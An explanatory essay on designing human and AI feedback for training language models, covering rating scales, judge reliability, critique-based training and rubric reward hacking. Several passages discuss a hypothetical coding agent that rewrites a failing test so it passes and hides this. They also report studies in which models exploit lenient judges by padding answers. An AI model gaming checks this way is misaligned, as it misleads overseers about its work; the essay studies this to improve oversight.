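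Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories*, concluded from simulated data that a scale needs at least four options and gains little beyond seven. But Preston and Colman cite a 1971 study in which two or three options were enough, and *Contributed Paper Session (CPS)*, a volume of conference papers, cites a 2014 study in which five points gave better data than seven or 11. Four to seven options seem a reasonable default for rating how good a session was. This range does not apply to the number of fault labels a developer needs, because faults differ in kind rather than degree.

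### The wording of the options

The words attached to the options can matter more than their number. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018) analyses an experiment on a large online freelance marketplace, where 66,755 clients submitted feedback over 90 days. The marketplace randomly assigned clients to seven groups. Six groups saw an extra, private question about the freelancer, with different wording for each group, and the seventh saw none.

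Two groups answered the question "How would you rate this freelancer overall?" on a six-option scale. One group chose a number from 0 to 5, and 80.6% of its ratings were 5s. The other chose from "Terrible", "Mediocre", "Good", "Great", "Phenomenal" and "Best possible freelancer!". On this and the other verbal scales, at most 35.8% of ratings were the highest option. A rating on a six-option scale can carry up to 2.6 bits of information, but it carries less than 1.2 bits on average when 80.6% of ratings are the same.

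The verbal ratings also better predicted whether clients would rehire a freelancer. During the experiment, clients were 1.56 times as likely as average to rehire someone they had called the "Best Freelancer I've Hired", compared with 1.18 times for someone they had given a 5. Clients almost never rehired someone they had given less than a 5, but few clients gave scores that low. Garg and Johari suggest that clients have come to regard 5 as the normal score for acceptable work and can give it without feeling dishonest. It is harder for clients to call an adequate freelancer the best they have ever hired.

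Rehiring is an imperfect measure of quality, since a freelancer may be busy or unwilling. But it is an action by the client rather than another opinion, so it is better evidence of validity than the restaurant study provides. Average ratings didn't drift upward over the 90 days, although Garg and Johari estimate that a client might become a full point more generous after giving 100 ratings. Paid raters of AI output pass 100 ratings quickly, so a developer who borrows this idea should check whether raters become more generous over time.

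AI judges also often give scores near the top of a scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate pairs of answers in which one had already been preferred. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the preferred answer higher only 50.1% of the time, and one smaller model did so 16.9% of the time, largely because of ties near the top.

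### Two options, and anything from good agreement to none

Recent studies of AI output show that the number of fixed options has little effect on how much raters agree. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), raters decided whether an answer broke a particular rule. Raters in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compared replies to people with dementia, and those in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) picked the more persuasive of two arguments. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, three raters gave the same conversations both a binary label and a preference label.

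| Study | What raters decided | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether an answer broke a stated rule | 0.76 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Which reply gave better care | 0.52 |
| *AttuneBench* | A binary label | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| *AttuneBench* | Which reply they preferred | −0.02 to 0.23 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Which argument was more persuasive | 0.12 |

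Agreement ranges from substantial to nonexistent, even though all these menus have two or three options. The figures come from different tasks and slightly different statistics, so small gaps between rows mean little. The comparison within *AttuneBench* is more informative because it uses the same raters. One pair agreed on 71% of binary labels but only 49% of preferences, which is no better than chance. To choose a preference label, raters must weigh every quality against every other, and they may reasonably weigh them differently. They have much less to weigh when the question is about one stated rule.

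People can also contradict themselves when the feedback format changes. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people and an AI judge scored answers separately and also ranked them in pairs, and the two methods gave conflicting preferences about 60% of the time. Many of these conflicts involved ties. People's separate scores tied in 41% of cases, but they called the answers equal in 31% of direct comparisons. When the scores favoured one answer, the ranking agreed more often than not.

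### The same judge on different forms

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) looks for the source of such conflicts inside five openly available models. One model rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. By switching off or replacing parts of the models' internal computation, the researchers found a shared part that forms a judgement, followed by separate parts that turn it into a rating or a yes-or-no answer. The inconsistency arose mainly in these final parts. A model's underlying judgement may therefore be more consistent than its answers, and developers with access to its internals could read that judgement directly. The largest model studied had 27 billion parameters, so leading models used as judges may work differently.

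*The Format is the Filter* by Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) compares sets of options most directly. Three AI judges scored the same 15,406 answers in five ways, and the researchers used the scores to pick the best answer to each prompt. When the judges could only answer "accept" or "reject", several answers tied for first place in 77–78% of prompts, so the choice among them was random. A scale from 0 to 100 produced far fewer ties, but the judges mostly gave multiples of five, so the scale was equivalent to only seven to 12 equally used levels.

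Kendall's tau-b, a common measure of how well two rankings match, nevertheless ranked the binary menu first for two of the three judges. Tau-b partly discounts pairs that the judge has tied. Suppose answer A is better than B and B is better than C, and a judge accepts A and B but rejects C. Tau-b is high, at 0.82, but a developer who breaks the tie at random picks A only half the time. Tau-a, a version that gives no credit for ties, is 0.67. For the two judges that matched the reference scores best, the binary menu led to a top-rated answer least often. The reference scores came from GPT-4, so these results measure agreement with another model, not with people.

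Comparisons had a different problem. Gondara and colleagues asked three judges to compare an answer with itself. Two called it a tie at least 95% of the time, but the third did so only 42% of the time and otherwise mostly favoured whichever copy came first. Such a judge could repeat its verdicts perfectly, and agree with another judge that had the same bias, without responding to the answers at all. Showing each pair in both orders reveals the bias and lets the developer cancel it.

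These differences had no detectable effect on the models that Gondara and colleagues then trained. Models trained on selected answers often did better than models trained on random ones, but no menu consistently beat another. The experiment could have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

### Judges can agree with each other and not with people

AI judges may agree only because they share a mistake. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), nine models and a group of people rated online comments on ten questions. On nine of the ten, the models agreed with one another more than the people did. When judging whether a comment was hate speech, the models had an agreement score (alpha) of 0.86, compared with 0.66 for the people. Yet the models matched the typical human rating less well on that question than on any other.

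In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six AI judges rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Each group's average ratings had a reliability of at least 0.94 out of 1 on every scale. Agreement between the two groups' averages was lower and varied by scale: 0.853 for 0–5, 0.805 for 0–10 and 0.840 for 0–100. Because raters could use fractions on all three scales, the study compared ranges of numbers and doesn't show how many options a menu should have.

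The high overall figures also hid large differences between tasks. The judges' averages had a reliability of 0.97 for deciding how similar two sentences were, but only 0.57 for rating summaries, where the students reached 0.93. Li and colleagues call this a "reliability illusion". On questions about truthfulness, each group was fairly consistent, with a reliability of 0.82 for the judges and 0.88 for the students, but the two groups agreed with each other at only 0.57 because they were not measuring the same thing.

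Many studies test a judge by comparing it with the majority or median human answer, which can make the judge look better than a person when it isn't. Suppose three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 75% of the time, independently. Any two of them agree 62.5% of the time. Their majority is right 84% of the time, so a judge that is also independently right 75% of the time agrees with the majority 67% of the time. That is almost five points higher than the agreement between two people, though the judge is no more accurate than they are. *STATe-of-Thoughts* makes this kind of comparison between its judge's 72% agreement with the majority and the 56% agreement between pairs of people. It also includes a fairer test, which compares the judge with one person at a time on how well each matches everyone else, and the judge did well there too.

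*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied a fairer comparison of this kind to three sets of software ratings. Overall, the best judges from the original studies matched the group less well than a single person did. The judges had seemed to do better than people on items that people disputed, but part of this advantage came from the unequal comparison and part from how researchers had selected the items. A held-out person put in the judge's place showed a similar "advantage" on disputed code summaries. Disputes were also common, with six raters' scores differing by at least two points on a five-point scale for nearly half the descriptions of code changes.

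Sometimes no single answer is right. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that a rater who thinks "yes" and "no" are both reasonable has to pick one if the form offers nothing else. Two raters can then give different answers despite sharing a view, or the same answer despite holding different views. In their test with comments that might be toxic, the usual way of choosing an LLM judge picked one that performed 34% worse than the one they chose by allowing for this ambiguity. They recommend letting raters select every reasonable answer, or adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it when both answers are defensible. This may lower raw agreement, but the labels then record raters' views more accurately.

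### Are written comments unreliable?

Medical training offers a good test because supervisors have long filled in forms that combine fixed options with free text. At the University of Toronto, supervisors assessed trainee doctors after each placement using 18 items rated from 1 to 5 and one comment box. Over 93% of the forms included a comment (Ginsburg, van der Vleuten and Eva, 2017, *The Hidden Value of Narrative Comments for Assessment*).

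Ginsburg and colleagues collected comments on two year groups of first-year trainees and sorted the trainees into sets of 15 or 16. Four doctors from outside the programme then ranked the trainees in each set using only the comments. The researchers measured the reliability of these rankings, meaning how much of their variation came from differences between trainees rather than between doctors.

| Comments available | One reader | Two readers | Four readers |
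|---|---|---|---|
| First three reports | 0.66 and 0.60 | 0.80 and 0.75 | – |
| Full year | 0.60 and 0.73 | – | 0.85 and 0.91 |

Each cell gives the two year groups. The gain from extra readers follows a standard formula. If one reader has a reliability of r, the average of k readers has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.60, two readers reach 0.75 and four reach 0.86. Readers with no list of options can therefore rank people quite consistently after only three reports.

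But the readers all saw the same comments. The study shows that they understood the text in similar ways, not that two supervisors who watched the same trainee would write similar things. Similarly, several developers would probably rank coding agents alike after reading one overseer's comments, but another overseer might have written different ones. A systematic review of 22 studies, *Using In-Training Evaluation Report (ITER) Qualitative Comments to Assess Medical Students and Residents* by Hatala, Sawatsky and colleagues (2017), generally supports using comments for assessment. It found that readers judge comments consistently and that the comments correspond to other measures of performance, but it found little evidence that they lead to better decisions.

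Even with 19 scales, these forms can record little more than two impressions of a trainee. In a post for the Royal College, Sherbino describes an earlier study by Ginsburg, Eva and Regehr of 903 reports on 63 trainees. Two broad factors, clinical skill and getting on with people, accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the 19 rated items. The scores had a reliability of about 0.5 over nine placements, but that figure can't be compared directly with those in the table because it includes disagreement between supervisors. Comments predicted later performance no better than the scores did.

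*Competencies and Feedback on Internal Medicine Residents' End-of-Rotation Assessments* found that written comments do cover qualities missing from the official list of competencies. Their focus also shifted from medical knowledge in the first year to independence, leadership and teaching later on. Trainees with lower scores, whom a bare score helps least, tended to get more specific and actionable comments. But 86% of the comments contained high praise, so allowing free text doesn't prevent inflated feedback.

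*Warnings in early narrative assessment that might predict performance in residency* notes that supervisors also often use vague or personal phrases whose meaning readers have to infer, even though 5–10% of trainees struggle and programmes often find out too late to help them fully. *Preparing Effective Narrative Evaluations for the Medical School Performance Evaluation* identifies polite rhetoric and bias as further problems. Experienced doctors may read such hints correctly, but an outside auditor might not.

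Regehr, Ginsburg and colleagues, in *Using "Standardized Narratives" to Explore New Ways to Represent Faculty Opinions*, tried a menu that keeps some detail. They interviewed 19 experienced supervisors, then wrote 16 short profiles of trainees so that a supervisor could choose the closest match. *Narrative descriptions should replace grades and numerical ratings for clinical performance* reports that supervisors agreed on how to rank the profiles. A similar menu for coding agents might include "solves the task but hides what it could not do". An overseer could recognise this more easily than a 2 out of 5 for honesty, but the menu would still miss any kind of agent that nobody had described.

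### When a menu makes overseers more reliable

A fixed set of options is most likely to improve reliability when each option refers to something overseers can check in the record. "The agent changed an existing test" is a better option than "the agent was dishonest", for the same reason that raters agreed more about a stated rule than about persuasiveness. But checkable options measure something narrower, since an agent can deceive people without touching a test. When overseers disagree because the question is vague or their values differ, fewer options may only hide the disagreement, and a clearer question or a "both are defensible" option is more useful.

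A developer can find out which is happening by having two overseers label the same sessions and calculating kappa for each label. Rare faults need a large sample. If 3% of faulty sessions contain concealed tampering, 100 faulty sessions will include about three cases, and the developer would need around 1,000 to get 30. Adding sessions that an automated check has flagged takes less work, but kappa depends on how common a fault is, so the developer has to calculate it separately for those sessions. To learn whether the overseers are right, the developer also has to include sessions where the right answer is known. Anthropic did this when it inserted a dangerous command into its testers' approval requests, and many of the testers gave the same wrong answer.

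## Do models learn more from labels or from written comments?

A model can learn slowly even from perfectly reliable labels, because each label carries so little information about what to change. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, shows why. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt earns a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The method then calculates

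adjustment = reward for this attempt − average reward for the group.

Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. A positive adjustment makes every part of the attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes every part less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets +0.875 and the other seven get −0.125 each. If an overseer rejected one of those seven because it rewrote the refund test after 40 sensible steps, all 41 steps get the same −0.125.

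If all eight attempts fail, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 92% of cases. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) points out that tasks the model rarely solves are the ones on which more guidance would help most.

A low reward also doesn't indicate which correction to make. *More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes fantasy. One system recommends finance books, and another recommends fantasy books the reader has already finished. Both may receive the same low reward, although only the first needs to change genre.

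A written comment carries more information than a score but less than a full demonstration. Ten words of English carry about 27 bits, so the 13-word comment about the refund test carries roughly 35 bits, while a verdict carries at most one. A demonstration would be a whole session in which an agent repairs the refund function and reports honestly on it. That contains far more information, but someone has to produce it, and Song and colleagues note that the developer of a leading model has no stronger model to copy from.

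### Getting from a comment to a better first attempt

Researchers were already training dialogue systems to predict written feedback in 2016. In 2023, a method called Reflexion had models store written reflections on their failures and reread them before the next attempt, without changing the models. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes other early studies in which researchers had a model revise its answer after a comment, then trained it on the revision and discarded the comment.

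Song and colleagues' first method, from February 2026, builds on this approach. In their experiments, they trained a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. A judge model about 30 times as large wrote critiques of its attempts, each up to 200 words long and ending with whether the attempt was correct. The model uses the critique to revise its answer, and training then changes how likely it is to produce that revision when it sees only the original task.

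In one task, the model had to find the shortest path through a small grid. It first answered that no path existed. After a critique pointed out a valid move it had overlooked, it found the path on its second attempt. A model trained on rewards alone got stuck answering "infeasible" for every grid.

The adjustment is the reward for the revision minus the average reward for the *first* attempts. If revisions were compared with one another, the model would often learn nothing from good critiques. If a critique makes the model right 95% of the time, all eight revisions succeed in 66% of groups, and every adjustment in those groups would be zero. If only one of the eight first attempts succeeded, subtracting their average gives each correct revision an adjustment of +0.875.

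In principle, the method should also correct for the model having seen the critique when it wrote the revision. But on a set of competition problems, the probabilities of the same answer with and without the critique typically differed by a factor of around e¹⁴². Multiplying by such ratios would make training unstable, so Song and colleagues leave out the correction and accept some bias.

The second method trains the model to predict each word of the judge's critique from the task and the model's own attempt. This runs alongside ordinary reward training. It lets the model learn from every failure, even when every attempt in a group fails, though the critique need not contain the right answer. A model trained this way can also critique its own work later, when no judge is available. In tests with up to five rounds of self-criticism, most of the gain came in the first few.

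The table shows how well the trained model did on its first attempt, without a critique. Multi-turn training, one of the comparisons, lets the model read a critique between two attempts and rewards both, but it has no step that trains the model to produce the revision from the original task alone.

| Task | Untrained | Rewards only | Multi-turn training | Trained on revisions | Trained to predict critiques |
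|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Distances in a grid | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 problems | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 problems | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Stories (out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are largest on puzzles, where the test problems closely resemble the training problems, and much smaller in mathematics. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the advantage over rewards alone is about half a problem.

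Multi-turn training used the same kind of critiques, but it mostly taught the model to correct its answers after criticism rather than to improve its first attempts. With a critique in view, the model solved 63.6% of the logic puzzles and 83.6% of the path problems on its second attempt, but its first attempts were no better than after training on rewards alone. The grid-distance task was a clear exception, and Song and colleagues don't explain why.

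They also tested how much the wording of the critiques mattered by replacing each one with a single sentence that gave only the verdict, "correct" or "incorrect". Training on revisions then worked less well. This is close to a direct comparison of labels and comments, because the training method stayed the same. With multi-turn training, the switch made little difference to first attempts at the logic puzzles, because that method conveyed little of the critiques' content anyway.

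But some critiques were almost demonstrations. The one about the grid listed every square on the route to the destination. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Its critic was rewarded when another model succeeded after reading its advice. On tasks that can be solved in one pass, the critic could learn to write out the whole solution for the other model to copy. Part of the benefit of "comments" in such experiments may therefore come from seeing the answer.

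### Adding other failed attempts

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents GOLF, a method that puts all of a model's failed attempts at a task, along with the judge's critique of each, into one prompt and has the model write a new set of answers. The model can then combine, for example, a good opening from one failed attempt with a good ending from another. If all the original attempts failed but a new answer succeeds, GOLF replaces one of the failures with it. The rewards for that group of attempts are then no longer all zero, so training can continue.

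On three chat benchmarks, GOLF needed 2.1 to 2.3 times fewer training steps to match the final score of a method that used only the judge's verdicts. Both methods used the same judge model. The step count leaves out GOLF's extra computation, which includes generating a second set of answers for every task and having the judge write critiques. The gain in final score depended heavily on the model. Across five chat and writing benchmarks, GOLF raised a Llama model's average score to 50.2, compared with 39.9 for the verdict-only method. For a Qwen model of the same size, the averages were 69.3 and 67.0.

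When Huang and colleagues removed the critiques, the average score on chat and writing fell by 18.9%, compared with 12.2% when they removed the other attempts. In mathematics, removing the other attempts lowered the score more (6.6%, compared with 4.9% for the critiques), even though the judge could see the correct answer when it wrote the critiques. The overseer doesn't have to write the other attempts, so a developer who can collect only a few comments could still get some of the gain by using other attempts.

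### Explanations, corrections and demonstrations

An overseer with time to write something could explain the mistake or just supply the right action. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, using agents that handled airline and retail customers or shopped in a simulated online store. An expert model reviewed every action and wrote both a critique and a correction for each wrong one. The researchers then trained the agents on the critiques, the corrections or both.

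Critiques alone worked better than corrections alone in all eight combinations of agent and task. The average advantage was 5.0 percentage points, but one combination gained 17.7 and the other seven averaged about 3. Critiques often imply the right action as well as explaining the mistake. Even so, agents apparently learned something from being trained to explain their mistakes that they didn't learn from being trained on the right action. Training on both gave the best result in most combinations.

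Full demonstrations were much less dependable. In the online store, agents trained to imitate the expert's successful sessions completed 15–19% of tasks, down from 24–43% before training. They had learned to search like the expert but not to stop, and kept looking for products until they ran out of turns. With airline and retail customers, however, demonstrations worked slightly better than critiques for two of the three agents tested.

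The expert could see the reference actions and the criteria for success. When it couldn't, the benefit of training on its critiques and corrections shrank by an average of 7.5 points on the airline and retail tasks, and two of the three agents did worse than they had when they learned only from corrections by the fully informed expert. Knowing the answer mattered more than being a stronger model. The expert model still improved by 4.3 points on the customer tasks and 7.9 points in the store when it trained on critiques of its own sessions that were written with the answers in view.

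### When extra information did not help

Adding information to training can also do harm. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a method called SDPO on programming problems. SDPO shows a copy of the model a successful attempt and any error messages, then trains the original model to match the copy's predictions. This gives the original model feedback on every word instead of one reward per attempt.

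Earlier tests found large gains, but they trained and tested models on the same problems and changed only some of the checks on the code. Adhinarta and colleagues held back half the problems for testing. On these unseen problems, training on rewards alone improved three models by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points, while SDPO lowered their scores by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points. Training a model with SDPO on one science subject also lowered its accuracy on other tasks by 7 to 17 points on average, while training on rewards alone slightly improved it. GOLF's 1.5-fold gain in efficiency on code comes from the same kind of test as the original SDPO result, so it may not carry over to new problems either. GOLF's chat and mathematics results don't have this weakness.

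Adhinarta and colleagues also studied a related method in which the copy sees a worked solution to a mathematics problem. Replacing that solution with one for a different problem made little difference or even helped, so the gains could not have come from the solution's content. Most of them came from the copy's habit of reasoning at length before answering. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) warns that for models that already reason this way, such word-by-word feedback can damage their ability to search for an answer.

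Neither method used critiques, and experiments by Maniparambil and colleagues suggest why that matters. They marked the errors in failed attempts at logic and mathematics problems, then gave a model the correct solution and measured how its word-by-word predictions changed. The predictions barely changed at the errors. When they gave the model a critique that quoted the faulty sentence, its predictions shifted just after that sentence, and its mistaken continuation became less likely. Finding a mistake takes a search, which a model that only scores each word doesn't carry out. An overseer who writes "it rewrote the refund test" has already found the mistake.

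Critics also often fail to find the errors. When shown the correct solution, GPT-5.2 quoted a passage close to a real error in 57–67% of failed attempts. A model with 1.7 billion parameters did so in only 18–21% of its own failed attempts.

### What comments cost, and what wrong ones do

In their study of recommendations, Chen and colleagues checked whether the content of comments mattered. A simulated user explained what was wrong with each recommended product, and the recommender tried again. When the simulated user could only write "I like it" or "I do not like it", the results were about the same as with no comments. The recommender did worse with a different user's comments on the same product than with no comments.

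Most of these methods have some protection against bad comments because they also score the revised answer. If a wrong comment leads to a failed revision, training makes that revision less likely. Training a model to predict critiques lacks this protection, so the model learns to reproduce mistaken critiques along with accurate ones. Song and colleagues expect that real comments, which are noisier than a judge's, will need filtering. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained on comments may learn to follow even wrong ones, which would also let an attacker who can insert comments steer the model.

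The judges in these training experiments were AI models, so the results provide little evidence about how much of people's time comments would take. *EnGRICH* (2026) does start from human critiques, but turns them into reusable criteria for an AI judge. As a rough estimate, suppose that an overseer takes 5 seconds to click a label and a minute to write a comment. If a chatbot's answer takes 30 seconds to read, reading it and writing a comment takes 2.6 times as long as reading it and clicking a label (90 seconds against 35). If an agent's session takes ten minutes to read, the comment adds only 9% to the total time compared with a label. Comments are therefore more worthwhile for long sessions, where a single verdict is also least informative.

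The extra training time need not rule comments out. The full recommendation system, which used comments as well as rewards, took 1.47 times as long to train as a version that used rewards alone, but the rewards-only version needed about 1.9 times as many steps to reach one particular level of reward. If the training times are for the same number of steps, the system with comments reached that level in roughly three-quarters of the time.

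### A good comment cannot repair a bad reward

These studies are reasonable evidence that comments can teach a model to do a task better, at least when the model has up to 31 billion parameters and the judge is much stronger than the model or knows the answer. None tested whether comments help with a fault nobody foresaw. An overseer who sees concealed tampering for the first time has no reference solution, and the reward may also be wrong.

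Suppose the reward for the coding agent is 1 if all tests pass. In all eight first attempts, the agent rewrites the refund test and earns 1. The overseer comments that it should restore the test, and in its revision the agent does so, fails to fix the refund function and admits it. The revision earns 0. Under Song and colleagues' first method, the adjustment is

0 − 1 = −1,

so training makes the honest answer less likely. GOLF would never use the comment, because it collects critiques only of attempts that failed, and these all "succeeded". A model trained to predict critiques would learn that the overseer objects to rewritten tests, but the reward would still favour rewriting them. It might even learn which kinds of tampering the overseer tends to miss. In all three cases, the overseer's comment is accurate and specific, and the agent goes on tampering until somebody reads the comment and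 changes the reward.

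## What happens when a model is trained against a fixed list of criteria?

A reward for passing tests measures one part of a coding agent's job and leaves out the rest, including whether the agent reports its work honestly. Employers have the same problem when they can measure only some of what they want from a worker. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents the standard model of this problem. A worker divides effort among several tasks, and effort on one task makes effort on the others more tiring. The employer can attach a bonus only to the tasks it can measure. The bonus increases the worker's total effort but also draws effort away from the tasks that earn nothing extra.

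Suppose a programmer fixes bugs, which the employer can count, and checks the fixes for hidden problems, which it can't. Each extra hour of fixing prompted by a bonus takes half an hour from checking. Neither task is much use without the other, so the value of a day's work is the hours of fixing multiplied by the hours of checking.

| Bonus for each fix | Hours fixing | Hours checking | Value of the day's work |
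|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Small | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Medium | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Large | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus for fixing bugs helps, because the extra fixing is worth more than the lost checking. A large bonus makes the work worthless, even though the programmer works 12 hours instead of eight and fixes more bugs than ever. If fixing and checking are equally tiring per hour, however the programmer divides the day, even a tiny bonus is a reason to stop checking altogether. A programmer on a fixed wage has no such reason and may as well do both. This lets Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why some firms pay fixed wages even though they have good measures of output and their workers respond strongly to incentives.

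A language model doesn't tire as a worker does, but improving one quality of its answers can still worsen another, since an answer can't include every relevant fact and also be short. Training has no equivalent of a fixed wage, because the reward drives the changes to the model. The closest equivalents to a smaller bonus are stopping training early and strengthening the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If the comparison with a worker holds, a model trained on a list of criteria should improve at first, then keep improving on those criteria while getting worse at whatever the list omits.

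### Scoring an answer against a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on medical and scientific questions. Each prompt has its own rubric. Criterion k has a weight w_k, which is positive if the answer should have the quality in question and negative if it should not. A judge records g_k = 1 if the criterion holds and g_k = 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

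R = [sum of w_k × g_k over positive criteria + sum of |w_k| × (1 − g_k) over negative criteria] / [sum of |w_k| over all criteria],

which is always between 0 and 1.

For the refund test, suppose a rubric gives 5 points for passing all the tests, 3 for a clear explanation and 2 for tidy code. The agent that rewrote the test can earn all 10 points, for a reward of 1. An agent that writes a clear explanation and tidy code but admits that a test still fails gets 0.5. Adding the criterion "changes a test to make it pass", with a weight of −10, reverses their ranking. The first agent now gets (10 + 0) / 20 = 0.5 and the second gets (5 + 10) / 20 = 0.75.

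This correction works only if whoever writes the rubric thinks of the criterion and the judge applies it properly. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish between these two failures. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. In each subject, one version learned from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another from a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the answers against the same criteria, but its marks were not used in training.

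Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it mostly erred by giving credit when it shouldn't have. In science, it wrongly gave credit for 19.8% of criteria and wrongly withheld it for 4.4%.

### When the judge gives credit too easily

Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit and calculated what share of this new credit, by weight, the whole panel rejected. Under the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end the panel rejected most of the model's apparent gains. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. With the weak judge, models of 14 and 32 billion parameters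 showed about the same rise in medicine as the small one.

A rising share alone doesn't prove that the model was exploiting the judge more. A judge that makes random mistakes keeps giving undeserved credit, which makes up more of the new credit once real improvements run out. But the weak judge's scores also kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, showed a similar pattern. The weak-judge model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277, while the strong-judge model finished at 0.316. Training with a weak judge was therefore better than no training, but the later steps undid some of the gain.

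The panel also makes mistakes, so some of the credit it rejected under the strong judge may have been deserved. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had marked, the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to sort 53,447 cases of rejected credit by cause. In 36%, the judge had given credit when only part of a criterion with several requirements was met. In 35%, it had assumed something that wasn't in the answer, and in 29% it had accepted something that was merely related. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting criteria into single requirements might prevent many of the mistakes in the largest group.

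In a typical case from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking. To find out how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had a model delete whatever met it, leaving only generic statements. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but these rates are far too high for that to be the main reason. If an answer earns the same mark with or without the required content, training can't teach the model to include it.

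Running three leading models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the trained model. They had it write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In every run, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the weak judge's scores did not indicate when to stop training.

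The same test helps explain why training goes wrong. The untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the medical rubric, but when it couldn't, training with the weak judge never raised its score above 0.38. The model could meet most of the criteria, but it couldn't reliably predict which facts the rubric for a given question would require. A model in that position can gain marks by mentioning as many facts as possible.

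### When the list is incomplete

Training did make answers longer, even with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical model from that run with the untrained model on 500 prompts, using the same three panel models to judge each pair of answers. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Excluding ties, they picked the same winner with and without the rubric on only 28% of prompts.

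The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was on criteria that required an answer to contain something. During training, the share of these criteria that the model met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. For criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content, the share fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers showed the largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the judges rated the answers as slightly less safe.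 The multitask model predicts this pattern if completeness earns the bonus. The theorem about fixed criteria establishes only that any list will miss some goal, but the goals that suffered here were ordinary ones, such as accuracy and relevance.

Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their explanation rests on correlations. They compared answers to the same prompt from different stages of training. Answers that met more of the criteria for including something tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to make more incorrect claims (0.20). Criteria for avoiding something had no such relationship with length. The proportion of claims that were wrong hardly varied with how many of the inclusion criteria an answer met, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims. Showing that the balance between the two kinds of criteria causes the problem would require training models on rubrics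 that differ only in that balance. The researchers also trained each version only once.

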